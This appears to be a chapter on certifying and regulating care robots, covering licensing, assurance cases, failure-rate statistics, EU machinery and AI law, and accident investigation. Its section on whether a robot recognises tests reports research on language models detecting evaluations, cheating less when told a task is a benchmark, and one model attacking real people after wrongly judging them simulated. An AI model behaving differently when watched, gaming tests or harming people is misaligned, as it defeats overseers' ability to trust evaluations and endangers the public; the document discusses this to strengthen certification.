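Medicine and nursing have codes too, but doctors and nurses also need a licence to practise. In Britain, registered nurses must have an approved qualification and a place on the Nursing and Midwifery Council's register. If a nurse bullied a competent patient into swallowing a pill, the patient could complain to the council, which could strike her off and so bar her from working as a registered nurse. An engineer who designed a reward that taught 10,000 robots to do the same could not be barred in this way, because there is no equivalent register. The ACM can expel a member, but the member can go on writing software. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in McNamara and colleagues' study knew that the ACM had a code.

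Robotics also lacks some of the conditions that make licensing workable. A nurse owes her duty to the patient in front of her, whereas a robotics engineer works for an employer, may never meet the people the robot serves, and often controls only one part of the training. A panel of nurses can judge a colleague against a long record of accepted practice, but there is no comparable agreement about how to write a reward for a care robot. Demand for licences may also be weak. The American council that sets licensing exams for engineers introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

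For each version of a care robot's model, one qualified person could sign the success criteria, the instructions to demonstrators and the rules for discarding recordings, as an engineer signs the plans for a bridge. She could lose the right to sign if she approved a reward that did not account for refusals. This may be better than licensing every demonstrator, which would be excessive and would put the burden on the people with the least say. Requiring a signature would work only if the law prevented a company from releasing a version without one and from firing her for withholding it.

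## Can a robot's conduct be certified before it is sold?

An engineer who approves a care robot's training works for the company that wants to sell the robot, so certification brings in someone from outside the company.

A certificate can cover a process, a product or a person. A process certificate confirms that a company followed a set procedure, for instance that it consulted residents before choosing the reward and recorded who labelled each attempt. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the example of a certificate for machine-learning processes from LNE, a French metrology laboratory. A product certificate confirms that a particular robot passed particular tests, such as 200 staged refusals. A personal certificate confirms that somebody is qualified. Since November 2019, for example, people in Britain have had to take a theory test before flying a drone.

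Buyers can easily confuse a certificate for a procedure with a certificate for a product, but a well-documented procedure does not guarantee a well-behaved robot. A nursing home that cares about refusals needs a product certificate and needs to know what the tests were.

### How a test becomes a requirement

A benchmark is a repeatable test for comparing robots. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) calls benchmarks informal standards because researchers can publish them without a committee's approval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology builds obstacle courses for mobile robots out of wood, which makes them cheap for other laboratories to copy. If a standards body adopts such a test and adds a pass mark, a certifier can test robots against it, and a regulator can refuse robots that have no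 certificate. Even a voluntary standard can have much of this effect. Electricians follow Britain's voluntary wiring standard because doing so is the most widely accepted way to show that an installation is legal.

A benchmark for refusals need not cost much either, since it would consist mainly of a script for actors. Some robot competitions score a whole task and a single function separately. A certifier could do the same, with one score for the entire evening medication round and another for whether the robot recognised a refusal. The ASIMOV benchmark tests a model's judgements about behaviour, but not the robot's subsequent physical actions.

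Certifiers also need a standard that states requirements, test methods or procedures, so they cannot use BS 8611, which only offers guidance. IEEE 7000 could support a process certificate. IEEE 7001, which defines testable levels of transparency, could support a product certificate, though neither standard limits things like how often a robot may offer a pill.

Even a good standard may have little effect where no regulator asks for it, and Winfield and Studley found such a gap in private homes. A British nursing home is a workplace, so the Health and Safety Executive arguably has authority over a care robot there. They write that the same robot in its user's own flat escapes regulatory oversight, and that no agency has the job of investigating an accident. This is a little too strong, because general product rules still apply. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework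 for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that authorities treat domestic robots variously as industrial robots, medical devices or electrical equipment, categories that have little to do with how a robot should behave towards people.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues ask what evidence could justify certifying a machine that makes its own decisions. They divide the machine's work into three layers. The *reactions* layer handles moment-to-moment control, such as keeping a glass level while the arm moves. The *rules* layer applies explicit instructions to ordinary situations, such as putting the pill away after someone refuses it. The *principles* layer takes over when the rules do not cover a situation or when following them would do harm.

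Suppose the user refuses her pill because it looks different from yesterday's. The pharmacy may have changed suppliers, or her daughter may have filled the box wrongly. A rule about refusals would have the robot put the pill away but would not require it to find out why the pill looks different.

Engineers can test a robot's reactions many times, in simulation and on the real robot, because they can measure the result, such as whether a glass spilled. They can also prove mathematically that a controller has some properties, such as stability, though often only for a simplified description of the robot and its surroundings.

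Rules allow stronger evidence through *model checking*, in which software explores every possible run of a model of the system and either confirms that none breaks a rule or produces one that does. Researchers have verified the decision-making part of an unmanned aircraft against some of the "rules of the air" that human pilots must learn. The result is only as accurate as the model and the rule engineers supply, and the method needs a decision procedure that software can analyse. If a maker only gives a language model its rules in the prompt, the certifier must rely on testing, which can reveal bad behaviour but can never prove its absence. The certifier could still verify a guardrail outside the language model.

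Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer and only a few attempts at proof. In one, researchers verified that an unmanned aircraft would follow a simple ethical ranking of outcomes in situations it had no rules for. Existing certification methods usually assume that engineers can list every hazard beforehand, but this layer exists for situations nobody listed. Even when a certifier thinks of such a situation and stages it, people may disagree about the right response. With the unfamiliar pill, the robot could call the pharmacy, call the daughter, or set the pill aside until morning. Someone with the authority to decide would have to choose the correct response before an examiner could grade the robot.

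One suggestion in the framework is to base certification on how people are licensed. A certifier would list what the exam for a human pilot or carer covers and look for an equivalent for the machine. Software could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them, so the certifier should test the machine in staged scenarios instead. The certifier would also have to list what examiners take for granted in people. For example, pilots don't have to prove that they would notice if a wing came off, and a nursing exam probably doesn't test whether candidates would stand holding out a glass of water for 40 minutes.

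The tests must also set a minimum for how much the robot does. Fisher and colleagues point out that an air traffic control system could prevent every conflict in the air by grounding all aircraft. A care robot that never offered anyone a pill would have a perfect record on refusals, so a certifier should also count the doses it offered on time.

### Assurance cases

When no single test can settle whether a system is acceptable for a stated use, engineers often write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that it is. The main claim, such as "this robot handles refusals acceptably in nursing homes", is supported by narrower claims, which are supported by test results and records. A reader who doubts the conclusion can trace it back to the step that seems weak.

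Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method, developed at the University of York, for components that learn from data. It has six stages, each of which adds a part of the argument. Suppose the component is a model that recognises refusals from speech and gesture:

1. The team states what the robot as a whole needs from the model.
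2. It turns this into something measurable, for instance that the model may miss no more than one refusal in 100, including those of people who only turn their heads.
3. It collects suitable data.
4. It trains the model and tests it.
5. It verifies the model against the requirements with separate data.
6. It installs the model in the robot and tests the two together.

If the model turns out to miss turned heads, the team goes back to collect more examples or rethinks the requirement.

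A requirement can change a lot when a team makes it measurable. In one of the guidance's examples, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The method requires 34 separate pieces of evidence for a single component.

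AMLAS is mainly for models that a company trains once, on labelled examples, although Hawkins and colleagues think parts of it may help with reinforcement learning. It also assumes that the requirements it receives from the rest of the system are correct, and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system. That is sensible for a brake, but with a care robot people mainly disagree about the requirement itself, such as whether the robot may ask once or three times.

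*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a template for arguing that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The argument has to address justice, benefit, the avoidance of harm and respect for people's autonomy, with transparency supporting these four principles. The paper applies the template to an imaginary robo-taxi service, so it can't show whether the method leads to better decisions.

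The autonomy section of the care robot's case might cite 200 staged refusals, and a critic might reply that none of the actors played a confused patient. That exchange would improve the tests. But a maker that writes its own case has a strong incentive to seek evidence in its favour, especially if it also pays the certifier. The certifier should probably have the right to add its own objections and publish them with the case.

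### Labels for ethical AI

A few organisations already offer ethics certificates. The IEEE runs a scheme called CertifAIEd, which it says covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE trains and licenses assessors, who then examine products. New lead assessors pay IEEE $999 a year, and a registry lists assessed products. In November 2024, IEEE said in a press release on Business Wire that it had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, but that figure does not show how many products have passed an assessment. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a Dutch non-profit, has promoted a quality mark for robots, but figures on its uptake are hard to find.

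Certificates for electrical products are far more common than ethics certificates. The testing company Nemko reports in *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available* (2026) that this international scheme issued 134,403 certificates in 2025, 7.4% more than the year before. This is probably mainly because makers of electrical goods often need proof of safety to enter a market, whereas an ethics label is optional. A nursing home would learn little about refusals from a CertifAIEd assessment, since none of its four criteria deals directly with pressure on a user.

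### How long does a clean test have to be?

Suppose a certifier runs a robot for n hours and sees no failures. The robot may still fail sometimes, but the certifier can calculate an upper bound on how often. If the chance of a failure in any one hour is p, the chance of n hours in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n.

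To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours, the certifier needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. One robot running day and night would take almost three and a half years to complete them, and 100 robots would take about 12 and a half days. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested, so the certifier would then need roughly 47,000 hours. The 95% confidence means that a robot that fails more than once in 10,000 hours would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

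Even at one failure per 10,000 hours, 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would produce about eight failures daily. A robot that handles 200 staged refusals without a mistake could still mishandle up to 1.5% of refusals. If 10,000 such robots each met one refusal a week, they could put up to 150 people under improper pressure in that time.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The hours are independent and equally risky. If 100 robots spend 300 hours each in 100 homes, and failures depend mainly on who lives there, the certifier has really sampled 100 homes. The result then shows only that things go wrong in fewer than 3% of homes.
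- The test resembles ordinary use. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, summarises the view of Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who lists what a home can add: children, pets, clutter, half-hidden objects and changing light.
- Somebody notices every failure. If observers miss half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. A dropped glass is obvious, but observers may disagree about whether a second offer was too insistent.
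- The robot's software stays the same throughout, which later updates will often prevent.
- The certifier counts every attempt. A robot that mishandles 1.5% of refusals has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 without a mistake. If its maker repeats the test 20 times and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 64%.

Simulation can supply 30,000 hours of testing quickly, but it makes the assumption that tests are realistic harder to defend, since humanoids do far better at household tasks in simulation than in real homes. Proof can reduce testing in some areas. If engineers can prove that a guardrail always blocks a third offer once the robot has registered two refusals, the certifier can use its hours to test how reliably the robot registers refusals.

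### What if the robot recognises the test?

A capable model may behave differently when it sees signs that it is being tested, so even a very long test without failures could reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published evidence on this on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which summarises its tests of advanced language models before release. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

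Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models.

Some evidence suggests that models not only consider that they might be in a test but also act on that possibility. Anthropic audited its model Mythos 5.2 for internal signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the audits found such signs in 43% of transcripts, and complains that the company does not say how the behaviour changed.

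Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested a related model on a task that tempted it to cheat. Telling the model in one added line that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative.

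Suppose a care robot recognises 192 of its 200 staged refusals as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other eight are evidence of its ordinary conduct, and the certifier would not know which eight they were. If the robot handles all eight well, the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is about 31%, instead of 1.5%. The 31% comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials.

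None of these experiments involved a robot. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's summary, deals with language models working as software agents. Its findings matter for robots in which a language model decides what to do next and a second model moves the arms. The first model might recognise a test from an actor's stilted lines, or from a patient who has no history with the robot. A small model that only turns camera images into movements is unlikely to reason about tests, although it may move differently in a laboratory that looks like the place where it was trained. A dishonest maker could also design a robot to behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions software.

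One reply to the objection is that recognition may matter less than it seems. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving better because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's aim shifted the results a good deal, in opposite directions depending on whether the named aim was correct. This may fit with Peralice's experiment, in which the added line came close to naming the aim. A certifier would then do well to hide what it is measuring, for example by placing a few requests the robot should refuse among an evening's ordinary chores.

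Certifiers can also measure the effect. Cheema uses *evaluation invariance* to mean how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. To estimate this for a robot, a certifier could make the same request, one the robot should refuse, in an obvious laboratory and in an ordinary flat, and publish both failure rates.

Bad behaviour in a test should count even if the model believed the situation was unreal. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. A care robot could make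 the same mistake and treat a real patient as if she were an actor. Its maker should therefore not be able to excuse a failed test by arguing that the robot knew it was being tested.

The best evidence would come from ordinary use in real homes, but before a robot goes on sale, those homes have to be volunteers' homes. A certifier could let the maker place robots in 100 homes, then in 1,000, and approve general sale only if both trials went well. If no robot failed in either trial, the upper bound on the share of homes in which the robot goes wrong would fall from 3% after the first trial to 0.3% after the second, provided that the volunteers resembled later buyers.

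## What happens to the certificate when the robot goes on learning?

Suppose a care robot passes its trials in 1,000 volunteers' homes and goes on sale. A month later, its maker trains the shared model on what happened in those homes and sends the new version to every robot. The new version is probably better on average, but the certificate describes the old one. Nobody outside the company has checked whether the robot still stops when a user refuses her pill.

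Makers and regulators have four main ways to handle a certified robot that goes on learning. They can freeze its learning at sale, confine the learning within fixed limits, approve a plan of changes in advance, or let the robot change and keep re-assessing it.

### Freezing, confining and re-assessing

A robot is easiest to certify if it has stopped learning. In its guidance on testing, DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, distinguishes machine-learning systems that stop learning, and always behave the same way afterwards, from those that go on learning in use. But a robot that has stopped learning can't unlearn a habit it picked up before sale, such as nagging, or learn to understand a user whose speech has changed after a stroke. Freezing a model's parameters also doesn't always freeze the robot's behaviour, because some robots adapt by drawing on a stored history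 of their own actions. A certifier would have to check what the robot stores as well as whether its model can change.

DGUV's principle is that systems that go on learning must have no dangerous effect on safety functions. One way to achieve this is to let the control model learn freely while a fixed guardrail limits force, speed or the number of times the robot may offer a pill. A certifier's test of the guardrail then stays valid each time the control model is updated, as long as nobody changes the guardrail or the sensors and models it relies on. But the robot can learn anything the limits allow. For example, if it may offer a pill twice an evening, it can learn to make both offers very persuasive.

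Re-assessment can deal with changes nobody foresaw. A certifier could repeat its tests every year, after a complaint or, as China's guidelines on robot research advise, after a major update. Somebody has to decide which updates are major, and users are exposed to the new behaviour while the certifier gathers evidence. Repeating 200 staged refusals for each version would be fairly cheap and would show whether a robot had become much pushier, but would reveal very little about rare accidents.

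### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a detailed system for approving changes in advance. A maker normally has to return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves with more data, so in December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together.

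The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts of a plan for devices that use AI:

- a description of each change the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result against set criteria and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A version that fails the tests can't be released under the plan, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also state whether an update will be the same for all devices or will adapt some to a particular clinic or patient. A similar distinction would matter for a robot that learns from one household.

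A plan for the care robot might let its maker retrain the model that recognises refusals, so that it works for more accents and gestures. The protocol could require each new version to miss no more than one refusal in 100 on recordings the developers had never seen, and to do no worse than the certified version for users with slurred speech. The plan could rule out changes to the number of offers or to what counts as success. The certifier would then approve a range of possible robots instead of a single one.

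The tests should compare each version with the one the certifier originally examined. If each version only has to score within half a percentage point of the previous one, 12 monthly updates could lower the score by six points without breaking the plan.

Advance approval works best when the maker can predict a change and measure its result, as with improvements in a robot's ability to recognise refusals. But a maker can hardly describe in advance how corrections from thousands of households will alter a robot's tone of voice, so a plan would have to forbid or limit that kind of learning.

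The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar clause. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk need a *conformity assessment*, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets the legal requirements. They need another after a "substantial modification". Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" do not count as substantial if the technical documentation describes them.

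The clause leaves out most of what the FDA's guidance spells out, such as how to test an update. It also doesn't guarantee that an outsider will review the plan. The FDA reviews every plan it authorises, whereas under the AI Act the providers of some high-risk systems assess their own systems.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

A different law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will govern many robots in Europe from 20 January 2027. Usually called the Machinery Regulation, it replaces a directive from 2006. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gave several reasons for the change, including that software updates affect how a machine behaves after sale and that makers may be unable to assess all the risks of machine learning beforehand.

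A care robot for nursing homes would probably count as machinery. It is less clear whether a home robot would, because the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, and the maker might argue that its robot is such an appliance.

Makers may assess most machinery themselves. For some products they need a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. These include components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". They also include machines with such a system built in, but "in respect only of those systems". A safety function protects people from a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. For example, a camera system might stop the robot's arm when someone comes too close.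 The notified body would examine the camera system, but not the model that decides what to do when someone refuses a pill.

The maker can choose whether the notified body examines a sample of the design, examines each machine, or approves the maker's whole quality system. Approval of the quality system may suit frequent updates best, but like other process certificates, it gives a buyer less information about the robot itself.

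The regulation also sets three requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy:

- They must not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- They must allow the "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process" of software that ensures safety functions, and the data must remain available for one year.
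- It must be possible "at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays safe.

Other rules apply to control systems in general. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A log must show which versions of safety software were loaded onto the machine after sale, and each entry must remain available for five years. The records are kept "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses would not give a daughter the right to see them if she wanted to know why the robot had kept offering her mother a pill.

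So the EU regulation mainly confines learning, but it also allows for planned change. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, a maker's risk assessment should cover the software updates it foresees at the time of sale and any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. A later change counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, only if it is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer", affects safety, and makes certain new protective measures necessary.

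A monthly update that the maker planned from the start would therefore not count, however much it changed the robot. Unlike the FDA's guidance, the definition doesn't call for a test protocol, so a maker might describe its plans in very general terms. If a notified body has examined the design, the EU's standard procedure also requires the maker to tell that body about changes to the approved design that may affect its conformity.

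These rules cover safety functions, not a robot's values as such. The regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". A regulator might argue that weeks of pressure damage a patient's health, but nobody drafted these clauses with that in mind. The closest they come to regulating manners is an ergonomics requirement that self-evolving machines should, where relevant, "respond to people adequately and appropriately" and explain their planned actions to operators. But an operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, and a patient who is only refusing a pill may not count as one.

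The rule about a "defined task" could affect the robot's conduct indirectly. If the maker defined the task as offering a pill at most twice, a third offer would fall outside it. But the maker writes the definition and could instead choose "make sure residents take their medication", which would not rule out a third offer.

### Does "self-evolving" cover a model trained only before sale?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a safety system that keeps learning in use, but lawyers and certifiers disagree about whether it also covers models that learned only before sale, which are far more common.

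Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broad reading of the term that includes systems that have finished learning. It argues that a system that learned its behaviour is hard to predict even after it stops learning. A neural network with fixed parameters still responds to situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Slides for industry from the law firm Osborne Clarke (*MVO und Product Compliance*, 2026) and the Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie (*Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung*, 2026) give a narrow reading that excludes fully trained systems. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Intertek sells assessments and the association's members would have to pay for them.

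Each side can find support in the recitals. According to one, outside assessment is not meant for software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen neural network can no longer learn, which supports the narrow reading. But its developers trained it instead of programming its responses, so it is hard to say that it fits the second description. Another recital justifies outside assessment by the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of self-evolving systems, and a frozen network can have all four characteristics.

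The narrow reading seems to fit the main text somewhat better, although the broad one fits the stated reasons. If every trained model were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The regulation also requires makers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests a change after sale. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave machinery with built-in AI that performs a safety function as an example of what to add to the high-risk list, but the legislators later chose narrower wording.

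The narrow reading looks odd when robots use shared models. Suppose one robot's safety system adjusts a few parameters each night, while another robot gets a new safety model from its maker every month. The first system clearly needs a notified body. The second robot's maker could argue that its system never evolves by itself because each new model arrives fully trained, even though that system's behaviour may change much more than the first's.

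For some products the dispute may make little difference at first. Devices that detect people are on a separate list in the regulation, and their makers can avoid a notified body only by following *harmonised standards* that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the EU recognises as a way of showing compliance. Until suitable standards exist, a maker that sells a frozen AI person detector as a separate component will probably need a notified body under either reading. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that guidance on AI was still pending in April 2026, and that products with certificates under the old directive may need a supplementary certificate for AI safety.

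The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the drafters had not agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions when experts endorsed four other chapters on 5 November 2026. The Commission's guide will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). A standards official said at the same meeting that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. A suitable case may therefore take years to reach the court.

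### The Digital Omnibus

Under the original plan, the AI Act's high-risk rules would also have applied directly to some AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. It moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply.

The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers given to it by the EU's legislators. The Parliament or the member states' governments can block such an act. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to a summary by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), they must reflect, among other things, the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious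 incidents.

The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43, so the treatment of planned changes to machinery will probably still depend on the Machinery Regulation's looser definition of a substantial modification. Article 43(4) still matters for medical devices, which the Omnibus left on the original list, and a robot that manages medication might count as a medical device.

Supporters of the change wanted makers to follow one set of rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, describes this part as "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety". The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Without the change, the maker of a robot's camera system might have had to show compliance with two laws covering many of the same risks. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, makers should now not need a separate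 assessment under the AI Act. This matters most to small firms, and about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

The standards were late too. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Makers would have had to comply with new duties before there were agreed tests for most of them.

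Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that workers could lose protection. They imagine a forklift whose AI system should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver has to slam on the brakes. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act would have imposed specific duties on the system's maker, while the replacement rules do not exist yet and could turn out weaker. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may rely on those written for the AI Act, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

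The gap before August 2028 is less worrying than it first appears, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, workers will wait no longer for the machinery rules than they would have waited for the AI Act's. They lose a year compared with the original timetable, but the postponement causes that delay, not machinery's move to a different list.

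The unions have a better case on whether the change was needed and on what the new rules will contain. The AI Act already let makers combine its checks with those under other product laws, as the Omnibus's recitals state, so the EU could have reduced duplication without moving machinery.

Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The Omnibus ties a safety function in the AI Act to the provider's stated purpose, and its recitals exclude systems meant solely for things like user assistance or convenience. A maker might therefore describe a braking system as driver assistance. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, which should catch many such cases, but makers have a reason to try describing them this way. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, recommends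 using AI now for assistance functions with no formal safety role, because it is still difficult to prove rigorously that AI is safe. That is sensible if a conventional safety system remains in place and people don't come to rely on the assistant instead.

For a care robot, the biggest loss may be protection for fundamental rights. The AI Act aims to protect these as well as health and safety, but the Omnibus tells the Commission to add "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation. A patient's freedom to refuse a pill is easier to defend as a right than as a matter of safety. The AI Act would not have reliably protected that freedom, since its strict rules would have applied only if the robot's AI counted as high-risk. The delegated act could still protect it, because the Commission must ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, but the drafters would have to do so deliberately.

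### How quickly can a fleet gather evidence?

Under any of these laws, evidence about a new version takes time to collect. Suppose 1,000 robots each run for eight hours a day, for a combined 8,000 hours a day. By the 3/n rule, showing that failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, which the fleet can complete in under four days. But severe harms, such as a robot falling on a frail patient, have to be much rarer. To show that they happen less than once in 10 million hours, the fleet would need 30 million hours without such a harm, which would take about ten years.

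| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 1,000 robots | Time for 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.75 days | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 375 days | 3.75 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 10.3 years | 37.5 days |

If the maker replaces the model every month, each version of the smaller fleet's software runs for about 240,000 hours. Even if nothing goes wrong in that time, the record shows only that severe harms happen less than once in 80,000 hours. After ten years the fleet would have used about 120 versions, and none would have run for close to 30 million hours.

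A larger fleet gathers evidence faster but also exposes more people to risk. With 100,000 robots, a harm that happens once in 10 million hours would occur about every 12 or 13 days. A maker can limit the exposure by trying each version on a small part of the fleet first, but then it gathers evidence more slowly. If 100 of the 1,000 robots got the new version first, even the least demanding test, which requires 30,000 hours, would take 37.5 days, longer than the month between updates.

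Operating hours from different versions of a robot can count together if the part that prevents the harm stays the same. Suppose a fixed device limits the force of the robot's arm, and engineers can show that it works whatever the control model does. Hours logged after each update to that model then still add to the device's record. This is a strong practical reason to limit what a robot learns, because the maker can improve the rest of the robot without losing years of evidence about its most important protections.

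Everyday conduct is much easier to check. If each of the 1,000 robots met one refusal a week, the fleet would meet about 4,300 in a month. If the robots handled all of them properly, the maker could be 95% confident that they mishandle no more than about 0.07% of refusals. The maker could then find out within weeks whether an update had made its robots pushier, as long as the robots recorded each refusal and someone judged their responses.

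## Who watches robots in use and investigates when they do harm?

A manufacturer that judges its own robots has a stake in the result, so it matters whether anyone outside the company can see the records and act on them. Aviation has had national accident investigators since 1915, and several proposals for robots borrow from its approach.

### The aviation model

In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) argue that people trust airliners because they are well designed, have to pass strict safety certification, and are investigated publicly and thoroughly when they crash. They suggest that some robots, such as driverless cars, need a regulator like Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and a body like the country's air accident investigators.

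Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. Certifiers test for hazards that somebody has already thought of. Investigators find hazards that nobody anticipated, but they can usually only make recommendations. A regulator can turn a recommendation into a requirement, and certifiers can then test for it. If investigators found that a care robot ignored users who refused by turning their heads, the regulator could require every manufacturer to handle that gesture, and the certifier could add it to the 200 staged refusals. Investigators who don't work for the regulator can also criticise its rules, though aviation oversight has still had serious failures.

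Air accident investigators try to prevent the next accident and leave blame to others. *Robot Accident Investigation* explains that nobody may use the information from a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. Most investigations are much smaller. Airlines and hospitals look into hundreds or thousands of minor incidents and near misses a year, often within days. England's health service receives more than 2 million reports of safety incidents each year, and only about one in 40 involves moderate or severe harm.

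Robots outside factories have no such system. The same paper's researchers learned only from a newspaper report that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre. A robot that wears its user down over several weeks would be even less likely to be noticed, because there is no crash and the user may be the only witness.

Winfield and Jirotka also want companies to govern themselves better. They say each company should publish a code of conduct, train all staff in ethics, assess the ethical risks of each product, publish how it does this, and let employees raise concerns without fear of their managers. Senior managers must also sincerely support these practices, though Winfield and Jirotka admit this is hard to prove from outside.

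### A flight recorder for robots

An *ethical black box* is a recorder that stores a robot's inputs, decisions and actions so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Winfield and Jirotka proposed it in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the recorder's contents. Anyone may use the draft and comment on it.

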